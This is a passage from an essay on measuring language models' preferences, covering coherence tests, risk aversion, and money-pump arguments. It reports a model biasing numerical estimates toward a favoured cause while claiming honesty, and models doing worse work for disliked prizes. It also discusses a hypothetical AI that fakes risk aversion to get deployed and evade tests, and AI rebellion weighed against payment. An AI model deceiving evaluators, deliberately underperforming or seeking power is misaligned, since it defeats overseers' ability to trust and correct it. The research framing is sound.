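They also check whether the exchange answers add up. If Y has to be $50 cheaper to match X, and Z has to be $30 cheaper to match Y, then Z should have to be $80 cheaper to match X. Ramsey assumed this transitivity of differences as an axiom, but he compared differences using gambles instead of money.

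The inconsistencies were large, persisted with repetition, and were worst between the two types of question. Hershey and Schoemaker had found a similar disagreement between methods in people. An analyst who uses only one type of question could easily miss the problem.

The test assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the user. A user who values each dollar more as money runs out can be coherent and still fail. For ordinary purchases, this makes little difference. If the user in the flight example has $5,000 and a logarithmic utility for money, Y must be $54 cheaper instead of $50, a difference too small to explain a gap of $70. The assumption would matter more for an apartment that takes up most of someone's income.

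None of this contradicts the evidence for consistent rankings, because a model that overstated every item's value by 20% would still rank the items correctly. In the flight example, though, its item answers would imply that Y must be $70 cheaper instead of $50. The figures are also a model's estimates of what somebody else wants, so a model could be bad at producing them and still have coherent preferences about its own tasks. The experiment has no gambles, so it doesn't test expected utility.

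### Gambles

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value a gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities. Their lotteries included coin tosses, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They used the model's choices to fit a utility for each lottery, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities already fitted to its prizes. The average gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and the MMLU score.

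The gaps in their plot range from about 0.3 to 1.0. Fitted utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3, so the gaps are about 5% to 17% of that range. They don't give the number of lotteries or the figures for individual models. They report only the size of the gaps, so we can't tell whether the models undervalued or overvalued lotteries, or whether coin tosses did better than other gambles.

They found a weaker trend, with a correlation of −0.68, for lotteries without stated probabilities. For example, they compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average of its utilities for the individual candidates. The comparison depends on how likely the model considers each candidate, so a gap between the two could come from its beliefs as well as its attitude to risk.

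The larger difficulty is that the prizes' utilities came from choice frequencies, so the comparison tests both whether the model maximises expected utility and whether the gamble scale and the frequency scale are the same. An agent whose utility for gambles is the square root of its frequency utility can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it values a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes at 0 and 1 on the frequency scale the same as a certain outcome at 0.25. The analyst expects 0.5 and therefore records a gap of 0.25.

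The two assumptions can also fail in ways that cancel out. For example, an agent might give the better prize a weight of 0.4 and have a utility for gambles equal to its frequency utility raised to the power 1.32. On the frequency scale, it would value a toss between 0 and 1 at ½ and a toss between 0 and ½ at ¼, as if it maximised expected utility. It would value a toss between ½ and 1 at 0.71 instead of 0.75, a difference an analyst could easily mistake for noise.

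Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each outcome is a piece of news whose value depends on what the model already assumes. For example, a model that believed cancer had already been cured would not care much about hearing that it had been. If putting an outcome in a lottery changes those assumptions, the prize is no longer the outcome that the model valued earlier.

The portfolio choices provide indirect evidence about gambles. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the formula

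value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. This is the expected utility of a return x for an agent with u(x) = x − βx². In the seven models whose scores they could read, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in log-odds. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011.

We can use these estimates to predict how the models would value coin tosses they haven't been offered. A toss between a 42% gain and an 18% loss has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. With its estimated β of 0.0031, Qwen 3 (8B) should value this toss as much as a certain 9.0% return. Ministral 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0114, should value it as much as a certain 0.1%. If the models actually valued the toss very differently, the formula would describe how they react to the phrase "standard deviation"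 rather than how much they value returns.

Ge and colleagues (2026) compared twenty models against a stricter standard than coherence, the highest expected payoff, and found that reasoning models came closer to it than conversational ones. The agent with utility √x in the earlier examples maximises expected utility, yet it would turn down many gambles with a better average payoff. A model that calculates each option's average payoff and picks the highest will pass every coherence test with sums of money, but this would only show that it can do arithmetic, not how it values outcomes that have no price.

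### A direct test of Debreu's conditions

Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Ford and colleagues do not test double cancellation or run the midpoint check. Mazeika and colleagues come closest because they use fifty-fifty gambles, but they compare these gambles with a scale built from sure outcomes. A direct test would build the scale from fifty-fifty gambles and check it with more of them.

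Returns on savings would make good prizes, because we know that models prefer higher returns and we can adjust a return by a tenth of a percentage point. The experimenter would first check that swapping heads and tails doesn't change the model's choices, and that the model values a coin toss that pays the same return on heads and tails as much as getting that return for certain. She would then use halving to find the first three midpoints between an 18% loss and a 42% gain, and run the midpoint check on them.

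The number of answers she needs depends on how decisive the model is. If it gives the better prize a weight of 0.4, it values the first midpoint at 0.4 and the toss between the other two midpoints at 0.352, as in the earlier example. If it is also as decisive about coin tosses as Buchanan and Foster found Qwen 3 (14B) to be about portfolios, it will pick the first midpoint 84% of the time, and about 14 answers are enough to detect the preference. A model as indecisive as Llama 3.1 (8B) will pick it only 52% of the time, so she would need about 4,000 answers. It makes sense to start with decisive models, or with models whose scores we can read directly.

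Double cancellation takes only three more questions. Let A be the 42% gain and D the 18% loss, and let B and C be the returns that the halving scale places at 0.71 and 0.37. The model chooses between

- C for certain and a toss between B and D,
- a toss between A and D and a toss between B and C, and
- B for certain and a toss between A and C.

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities picks a guaranteed C, then the toss between B and C, then a guaranteed B. The agent that gives the better prize a weight of 0.4 would have produced the same halving scale, but its true utilities for B and C are about 0.57 and 0.25. It gives the same first and third answers, but picks the toss between A and D in the second question. No utility function fits its three answers, which are the exact reverse of the incoherent answers in the earlier four-task example.

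This agent's preferences are slight, about 2% of the scale in each question. If it were as decisive as Qwen 3 (14B), it would choose the option it prefers about two thirds of the time in each question. The experimenter would need about 100 answers per question for an 80% chance of establishing all three preferences. Replacing the two sure returns with coin tosses between slightly different returns would mostly rule out a preference for certainty as the cause of a failure.

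A longer list of outcomes is not necessarily a better test. Random answers almost never pass the 35 questions about six outcomes, but an agent with a moderate distortion can. We might choose outcomes that the halving scale places at 0, 1/17, 4/17, 10/17, 12/17 and 1 to avoid near-ties, which produce false alarms, since no two tosses between these outcomes have the same expected utility. But the agent with a weight of 0.4 then gives the same 35 answers as an expected-utility maximiser. This spacing reduces false alarms from a coherent agent's noise but also hides moderate distortions, so the midpoint check and the three close questions are still necessary.

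The experimenter should check whether her test works before she relies on it. As Buchanan and Foster did for risk aversion, she could train one copy of a model to maximise expected utility and another to give the better prize a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, then run the whole procedure on both. If the results don't distinguish the two copies, a pass by a model without this training is very little evidence that its choices are coherent.

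She should also spread the answers over at least twenty wordings and both orders of the options, and run the test twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once letting the model reason first. Even with forty answers for every step of every search, this takes a few thousand answers per model, compared with the 179,000 that Mazeika and colleagues collected from each of theirs.

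## Whether measured utilities predict what the agent does

A model could give perfectly coherent answers about which outcomes it prefers, yet not act on those preferences in anything else it does. Its measured utilities would then describe only how it answers such questions. To use them for prediction, we need evidence that they also fit what it does in other settings, and at stakes larger than the ones we used to measure them.

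### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on four sets of outcomes. One set was about saving the lives of people of different religions, one about saving people of different nationalities, and one about saving animals of different species. The fourth was a list of political policies. They fitted utilities to each model's choices on each set, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

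Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for what the prompt described as a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

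Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the seven models did reliably better for preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change this.

The judges could detect extra effort. Entries written after an instruction to try as hard as possible beat entries without it 76.8% of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The effect of a preferred prize was at most about a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort.

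This result is hard to reconcile with a model that maximises expected utility over these outcomes. If effort didn't lower the model's utility, it would do its best for any prize better than no prize, and both entries would be equally good. But then asking for more effort wouldn't have improved the entries. If effort did lower its utility, the model should have worked harder for the better prize.

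Some prizes may have been worse than nothing to the model, which the fitted utilities can't show because their zero is arbitrary. A model should try to lose a competition whose prize is a policy it dislikes, and there are signs of this. When the prize was clearly harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written for no stated prize. In the main experiment, the preferred side won most often, 57.3% of the time, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps. Ackerman's post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) attributes this to worse entries for disliked policies rather than better entries for preferred ones.

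A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did change the models' work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first reply is weaker because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write a worse essay after reading the word "bioweapons", whether or not it believed anyone would fund them.

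Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of 2026. Their result still shows that accurate utilities alone are not enough to infer that an agent will be motivated in its work.

### Advice and estimates

Preferences affect what models recommend. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked the same models in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

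Asking for advice is very close to asking for a preference, though, so we would expect high correlations. When models were told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no effect. On longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent, preferences made no detectable difference.

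In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found an influence that is harder to dismiss. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above some threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it would send money to a bad cause. Other prompts swapped the causes. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause, although the user had asked for accuracy. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million.

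In the giraffe experiment, the model's answer decided which cause got the money, and the model only had to change a number. In the writing competition, the model had to produce better work to get what it preferred. This difference could explain why preferences affected only the first. However, Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Perhaps preferences matter more when the connection between the work and the outcome is direct.

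### Stated interests and chosen rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with where they went in a virtual environment. The researchers first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, then placed it in an environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move freely and read whichever letters it liked.

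With no prices or rewards, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters per session in its favourite room and about 2 in each of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 read 54.7% of its letters in its favourite room. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 26% in its favourite room, compared with the 25% that random choice would give.

In some sessions, the experimenters charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room and only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In others, they paid the model 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the criticism. Here are the average numbers of letters read:

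| Model | Favourite room costs more: favourite / criticism | Criticism pays more: favourite / criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were interested in their stated topics and that this interest affected what they did. We can't turn it into a utility scale, because the coins bought only entry, and in the reward sessions they bought nothing. The prices were also low. Each model had 200 coins, and one payment let it read every letter in a room, so it could afford the expensive room ten times. With only ten sessions per condition, a difference such as 3.6 against 3.3 could easily be due to chance.

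The models also made mistakes with money. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 behaved as if one payment were not enough. An analyst who didn't account for these errors would mistake them for preferences.

### Choice tasks and strategic play

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate errors from preferences. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen choice tasks, which were either standard tasks from behavioural economics or modelled on such tasks. The models also played three games against a partner that followed a stated rule. In one game, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the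 two players combined.

They fitted the same kind of utility function to both sets of choices:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e show how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. For the games, Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead the model planned, how much it discounted later rounds, whether it tended to repeat itself, and how often it chose at random.

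In the choice tasks, all three models weighted the partner's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, their weight on the partner's earnings (a) was close to zero, and they put much less weight on the environment than in the choice tasks.

Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. Abels and colleagues used the utilities from the choice tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The models may also treat tokens in a game as points to win and tokens in an allocation task as money to share. If so, the two settings offer different outcomes even though the numbers match.

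Utilities fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. Someone who wants to predict how an agent will bargain or share resources should measure its utilities in a similar setting, because coin tosses that affect only the agent's own prizes won't show how it treats a partner.

### The shape of the curve at high stakes

A halving scale from $0 to $100 also doesn't show what the agent would do with a million dollars at stake. One AI safety proposal depends on the answer. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. If such an AI turned out to have unintended goals, its developers could pay it to cooperate instead of trying to seize power.

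They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. Utility never rises above 1, however large w becomes.

Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would bring it enormous wealth W, and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it the promised sum x. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. With α = 0.01, cooperation is better if

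0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds when x is above 100·ln 51, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10¢ a day. The scheme fails if the AI considers success more likely than payment, as an extremely powerful AI might.

An AI can also be too risk averse. Thornley and MacAskill point out that it might then steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. But the risk-aversion parameter α can be much smaller than 0.01. With α = 0.000001, the necessary payment is $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI.

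We can work out what a low-stakes measurement would show for these two agents, and for two agents whose utility has no upper limit:

| Utility of x dollars | Sure sum worth a toss between $100 and $0 | Payment that prevents rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| x | $50 | 98% of W |
| √x | $25 | 96% of W |
| 1 − exp(−0.01x) | $38 | $394 |
| 1 − exp(−0.000001x) | just under $50 | $3.94 million |

The agent with utility √x is the most cautious of the four when the prize is $100, yet it would want almost everything it could gain from a rebellion. The last agent's certainty equivalent is about a tenth of a cent below $50, so no experiment with $100 prizes could distinguish it from the risk-neutral agent in the top row. We would need prizes of about $1 million to see its curve as clearly as we see the third agent's curve at $100. Measuring the lower part of a utility curve precisely doesn't help if the decision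 depends on whether the curve levels off at higher amounts.

### Training on small gambles

Developers could try to train an agent to have the right curve. They can only afford to train on small gambles, so Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to huge ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, aiming to make it choose like an agent whose α was 0.01. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Since no economy contains that much money, they told the model in the prompts to treat the dollar figures as representing quantities of resources.

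In each test question, a "Cooperate" option gave a higher chance of a modest prize and a "Rebel" option gave a lower chance of a vast one. The untrained model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. After training, the figures were:

| Method | What it does | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | trains the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | does the same, but 300 questions have two or three equally good best options | 70% |
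| Direct preference optimisation | trains the model on 600 pairs of answers to favour the risk-averse one over the one with the higher average payoff | 52% |
| Activation steering | shifts the model's internal activations while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. This generalisation is impressive, but they say it is not yet consistent enough for a failsafe. If a model cooperated 70% of the time, with each case independent, it would cooperate ten times in a row only 3% of the time.

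The test also doesn't show that the model learned the curve. When both prizes are in the millions, the target agent's utilities for them are both almost 1, so it picks the likelier prize. A model that had learned only to pick the likelier prize would give the same answers. That rule would give the wrong answer in a choice between $5 for certain and a 75% chance of $600, where the target agent takes the gamble.

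Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, checked for this kind of shortcut by changing the question format. They hid the decision inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the percentages with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. When there was no menu of options, models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods often replied in the format of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble.

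Dhoot and colleagues also trained a copy of a model to respond, without a special prompt, like another copy whose prompt contained a short description of a risk-averse character. The training questions were open-ended and never had two options with stated probabilities. On two Qwen models, the best version chose correctly in 90% and 95% of the questions with changed formats, compared with 46–57% for the earlier methods. On two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every gamble that the target agent would only just have accepted. A halving scale could be used to measure how far its certainty equivalents had dropped below the target agent's.

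### When the agent doubts the gamble

Nobody paid Qwen3-8B anything, and a more capable model would know that it couldn't be paid. But this kind of doubt doesn't always distort preferences. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that the experimenter will honour its choice, and that otherwise nothing will happen. Each option then becomes a gamble that gives the option with probability r and nothing otherwise. By the independence axiom, the agent's preference between the two options stays the same, even if r is only 1%.

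This fails if the agent doubts some prizes more than others. A model that believes it would get a $50 prize but not a very large one will look risk averse at high stakes even if it isn't. Disbelief probably had little effect on the untrained Qwen3-8B, which hardly ever chose the safe option, but it could affect a model that thinks harder about whether an offer is plausible.

When r is small, other motives can also influence the agent's answer. If the agent is almost sure that the prizes are imaginary, it may care more about how its answer affects the experimenter than about the prizes. Tagliabue and Dung report that in pilot sessions, Opus 4 often suggested that the hostile letters were a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics, and that it stopped doing so after they changed the letters.

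A risk-neutral AI might want its developers to deploy it and know that they will only deploy a model that seems risk averse. If they offer it $40 for certain or a coin toss between $100 and nothing, taking the $40 costs it $10 on average. It will take the $40 if deployment is worth more than $10 to it. It can answer all the other questions by calculating what an agent with α = 0.01 would do. Its answers would then be perfectly coherent, so double cancellation and the midpoint check would not reveal that it is risk neutral.

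An agent gives up more by such imitation when the gambles are paid out for real. The developers can draw one choice at random and pay only for that, as Davidson and Suppes did with gramophone records, because a small probability of payment r is enough as long as the agent trusts it. The prizes have to be something the agent can use, such as computing time, and a public record of past payments would help make the offer credible. Real payment works well with a careless or sceptical agent, but less well with an AI that hopes to gain vast resources after deployment, since no affordable prize could compete with that.

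A truly risk-averse AI has little to gain from a small chance of vast wealth, so it has little reason to lie about its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral AI has a strong reason to pretend to be risk-averse. So if an AI may be answering strategically, its risky choices are probably sincere, and they are much better evidence of its attitude to risk than its cautious ones.

Experimenters can also measure preferences without asking about them. Betley and colleagues detected the models' bias by changing one detail of an ordinary-looking request and comparing the answers, so they didn't have to trust what the models said about their own honesty. We could put fifty-fifty gambles into routine work in the same way. An agent running computing jobs might choose repeatedly between a machine that always gives it 40 minutes and one that gives it 100 minutes half the time and none otherwise. The gamble would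 be real, and it wouldn't look like a test. We can't do this for the highest stakes, because developers need to keep the agent from getting a real opportunity to seize vast resources.

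## Whether an incoherent agent loses by its own standards

An agent that answers sincerely and fails one of these tests is harder to predict, because no single utility function fits its choices. Writers on AI safety have often argued that it also harms itself, because someone can offer it a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leave it worse off by its own standards. They expect developers and competitors to put pressure on such agents, so that capable AI systems come to act like expected-utility maximisers. If they are right, a failed test is a sign that the agent is unfinished, and its successors will probably pass.

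Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a well-known version of the argument, holds that if we can't describe an agent's choices with consistent utilities, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

### A cycle that costs $60

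The standard example is a money pump. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because he would give up only a little pay for more prestige. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large.

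He already has an offer of A. He pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the offer he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

A candidate who knows that exactly three offers are coming can avoid this. He can see that he would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he stops after the first trade. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A, which is not a loss by his own standards.

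Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for free, and if he refuses that too, C for free. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C over A, so at the second he is choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus $20. He prefers A minus $20, so his foresight leads him to pay for A, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

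### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Debreu's includes a claim about losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that lose money for certain, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

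Gustafsson tries to defend the axioms with money pumps, but these arguments have substantive premises, and his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. His defense therefore depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to lose anything.

Suppose an agent can't rank summarising a report against debugging a program, and adding or removing ten minutes of computing time doesn't change this. It starts with the summary task and 30 minutes. We offer to switch it to debugging, and it agrees, since it has no preference. We then offer to switch it back to the summary task, but with 20 minutes. It has no preference here either, but if it agrees, it ends up with its original task and ten fewer minutes.

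Thornley's solution is for the agent to remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything it likes less than one of them. If it has given up the summary task with 30 minutes, it refuses the same task with 20 minutes and keeps debugging. This never requires it to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer the summary task with 20 minutes to debugging.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. In his view, a rational choice depends only on the options that are still available, and an option the agent has already given up is a sunk cost. On that assumption, he can construct a pump that forces a loss. Suppose the agent starts with the summary task and 30 minutes again, and we make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

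1. the summary task with 20 minutes;
2. the summary task with 10 minutes;
3. debugging with 30 minutes;
4. debugging with 20 minutes.

The agent might accept the fourth offer if it got that far, so it accepts the third to prevent this. At the second offer, it is then choosing between a 10-minute summary and 30 minutes of debugging. It can't rank these, so it might end up with the summary. To prevent that, it accepts the first offer and loses ten minutes it could have kept by refusing every offer.

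An agent that remembers its refusals does not need to guard against such a loss. After refusing 20 minutes it will refuse 10, and after refusing 30 minutes of debugging it will refuse 20. Thornley adds that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction about what agents will do. Even if ignoring past options were rational, we would have little reason to expect a capable agent to ignore them when remembering them protects it.

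I think Thornley has the better argument, but the solution requires the agent to remember what it has refused. A language model usually starts each conversation with no record of the last one, so somebody could make the first offer in one conversation and the second in another. The developer would have to store the agent's refusals.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea into a general rule. The agent considers whole plans and chooses an acceptable one that no other acceptable plan dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

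Readers of Thornley's post also worried that an agent bound by its past choices will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that some options always remain unranked, however many choices the agent makes. But past choices can still affect test results. If an agent turns down the 30-minute summary and we later offer it the 20-minute version against debugging, it will choose debugging every time, which looks like a strict preference. We should therefore ask these questions in separate conversations with no shared memory.

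### Replies to Thornley

Some readers objected to the title, pointing out that the theorems exist and do establish what an agent must be like if it satisfies certain principles. One added that a very powerful AI could violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up, which nobody had denied. Thornley accepts that people can use the word "coherence" as they like, but disputes the weaker claim that every agent that violates the axioms would lose in at least one possible situation. The agent that remembers its refusals is a counterexample.

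Another reply is that critics focus on the wrong theorem. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, while Dutch books and the complete class theorem derive them from the agent's choices. This matters when an agent violates independence, because the supposed loss depends on the stated probabilities being correct. An agent that thinks the coin is biased may be making a good trade by its own standards. The commenter compares this to "statistical arbitrage" in finance, which makes money only if the trader's model is right. Another commenter answers that one source of randomness that both sides trust is enough, since we can measure the agent's other probabilities against it. Ramsey's test for a one-half event provides such a source. None of this helps show that the agent's preferences are complete.

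Arguments about belief at least let us calculate how large a loss is. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a system whose current prediction differs from the average of the predictions it expects to make after learning more. If the two distributions are a distance D apart, the most an opponent can be certain of taking is D/(1 + D) of the system's wealth. A system that gives rain a 50% chance now, but expects its later forecasts to average 75%, could lose a fifth of its wealth, even though either forecast might be accurate.

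The most practical reply is that training will remove harmful violations whatever the theorems prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the dominant way to train AI agents is reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. But training can only remove a violation that lowers the agent's reward during training, and few training tasks include anyone who runs a money pump. Laibson and Yariv argue that competition may even protect incoherent agents, because competitive markets drive out traders who profit from money pumps. An agent that does come under pressure can follow Thornley's rule, which stops the losses without completing its preferences. I expect training to remove cycles in the kinds of choice an agent makes often, and to have much less effect on the rest.

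### The case against expected utility as a standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that expected utility is a poor standard for both people and AI systems. People often have values they can't weigh against each other. An assistant that filled in the missing comparisons might steer its users towards one career or one form of society before they had formed a preference. Bradley, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. We can always extend preferences that meet this condition to a complete ranking.

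Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that maximising expected utility is often computationally intractable. Although this is a good excuse for inconsistent long-term plans, it is a poor one when the agent only has to compare a coin toss with a sure outcome. They also complain that any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. That objection is weaker here too, because the experimenter fixes the list of outcomes before seeing any choices.

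Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a stronger argument about safety. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for completing an easy request and 5 for a hard one, and maximises its total. It has a reason to persuade users to make easy requests. They propose giving the assistant complete preferences only among histories with the same sequence of requests, and no preference between one sequence and another. It would still do each task well, but would have no reason to influence which tasks it gets.

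Researchers have built small agents of this kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. Training rewarded the agents for choosing each available game length equally often and for doing as well as possible given the length. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both. Nobody knows yet whether this works for large models. If it does, such an agent will keep choosing at random between a long game and a short one after we add a small prize to one of them, and so will fail our test for missing preferences, as its developers intended.

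Forced choice is the wrong way to test an agent that can't compare some options. The economic theory of revealed preference assumes that an agent can compare any two options, so it "allows no incommensurability" (*AI Agents and Hard Choices*, 2025). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a fully rational subject can look less than rational when she is made to choose between options she can't compare. We could instead let the agent answer that it can't rank two options, and run the linear programming test only on its strict preferences. If the test finds a utility function that fits them, the agent's preferences are incomplete but not contradictory.

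### Which failed tests come with a loss

Stable cycles are the clearest case of an agent losing by its own standards. The agent loses money however things turn out if it will pay a little for what it prefers, cares about the outcomes and not about the trades themselves, and considers only the options still open. It could protect itself by remembering what it gave up, but unlike the agent with gaps, it would then have to act against a preference. For example, the candidate who refuses the dean's third trade keeps B even though he would rather pay the $20 and have A. It is hard to think of a reason to design an agent like that.

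A breach of double cancellation also leads to a loss, but under stronger assumptions. Take the earlier agent that gives the better prize in a toss a weight of 0.4. It draws one of three equally likely tickets, which determines the gamble it holds, and we then offer to exchange that gamble for another for ten cents:

| Ticket | The agent holds a toss between | For ten cents it can have |
|---|---|---|
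| 1 | $0 and $90.25 | a toss between $12.25 and $25 |
| 2 | $12.25 and $90.25 | a toss between $0 and $225 |
| 3 | $25 and $225 | $90.25 for certain |

The agent pays every time, because these are the three preferences that violated double cancellation. But before the draw, both columns give it a one-in-three chance of $90.25 and a one-in-six chance of each of the other four prizes. It is therefore certain to pay ten cents for an exchange that doesn't change its overall chances. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay in all three cases. *Money pumping* gives the general reason: when an agent that satisfies independence trades a lottery for a better one, at least one result of the draw must leave it with something it prefers.

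This loss is less damning than the candidate's because the agent might be lucky and win $225 instead of $12.25. It has lost by its own standards only if it agrees that the draw and the coin are fair, and cares only about the overall chance of each prize. We could make the loss certain by having the agent hold all three gambles at once, with the same coin deciding all of them. But this works only if the agent values each gamble in isolation, which would make a coherent agent lose money too. The agent with utility √x would accept $26 for a gamble that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, then another $26 for one that pays $100 if the same toss lands tails, giving up a sure $100 for $52.

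A developer might want an agent to give extra weight to bad results, but a curved utility function can make an agent cautious without this drawback. I would therefore treat a clear violation of double cancellation as a defect, though a less serious one than a cycle.

Absolute priorities violate continuity, and Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for that axiom. An agent that puts avoiding a disaster above everything else will pay a cent to reduce the risk by one in a billion, and another cent to reduce it by one in a trillion. That may be a waste of money, but the agent values each reduction more than the cent, and its developers may have wanted exactly that.

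The failures that experimenters have found in language models are often cruder. If a model favours whichever option comes first, a seller can exploit it just by listing its product first. If order matters only when the model values the options almost equally, as Buchanan and Foster found, each such mistake should leave the model only slightly worse off.

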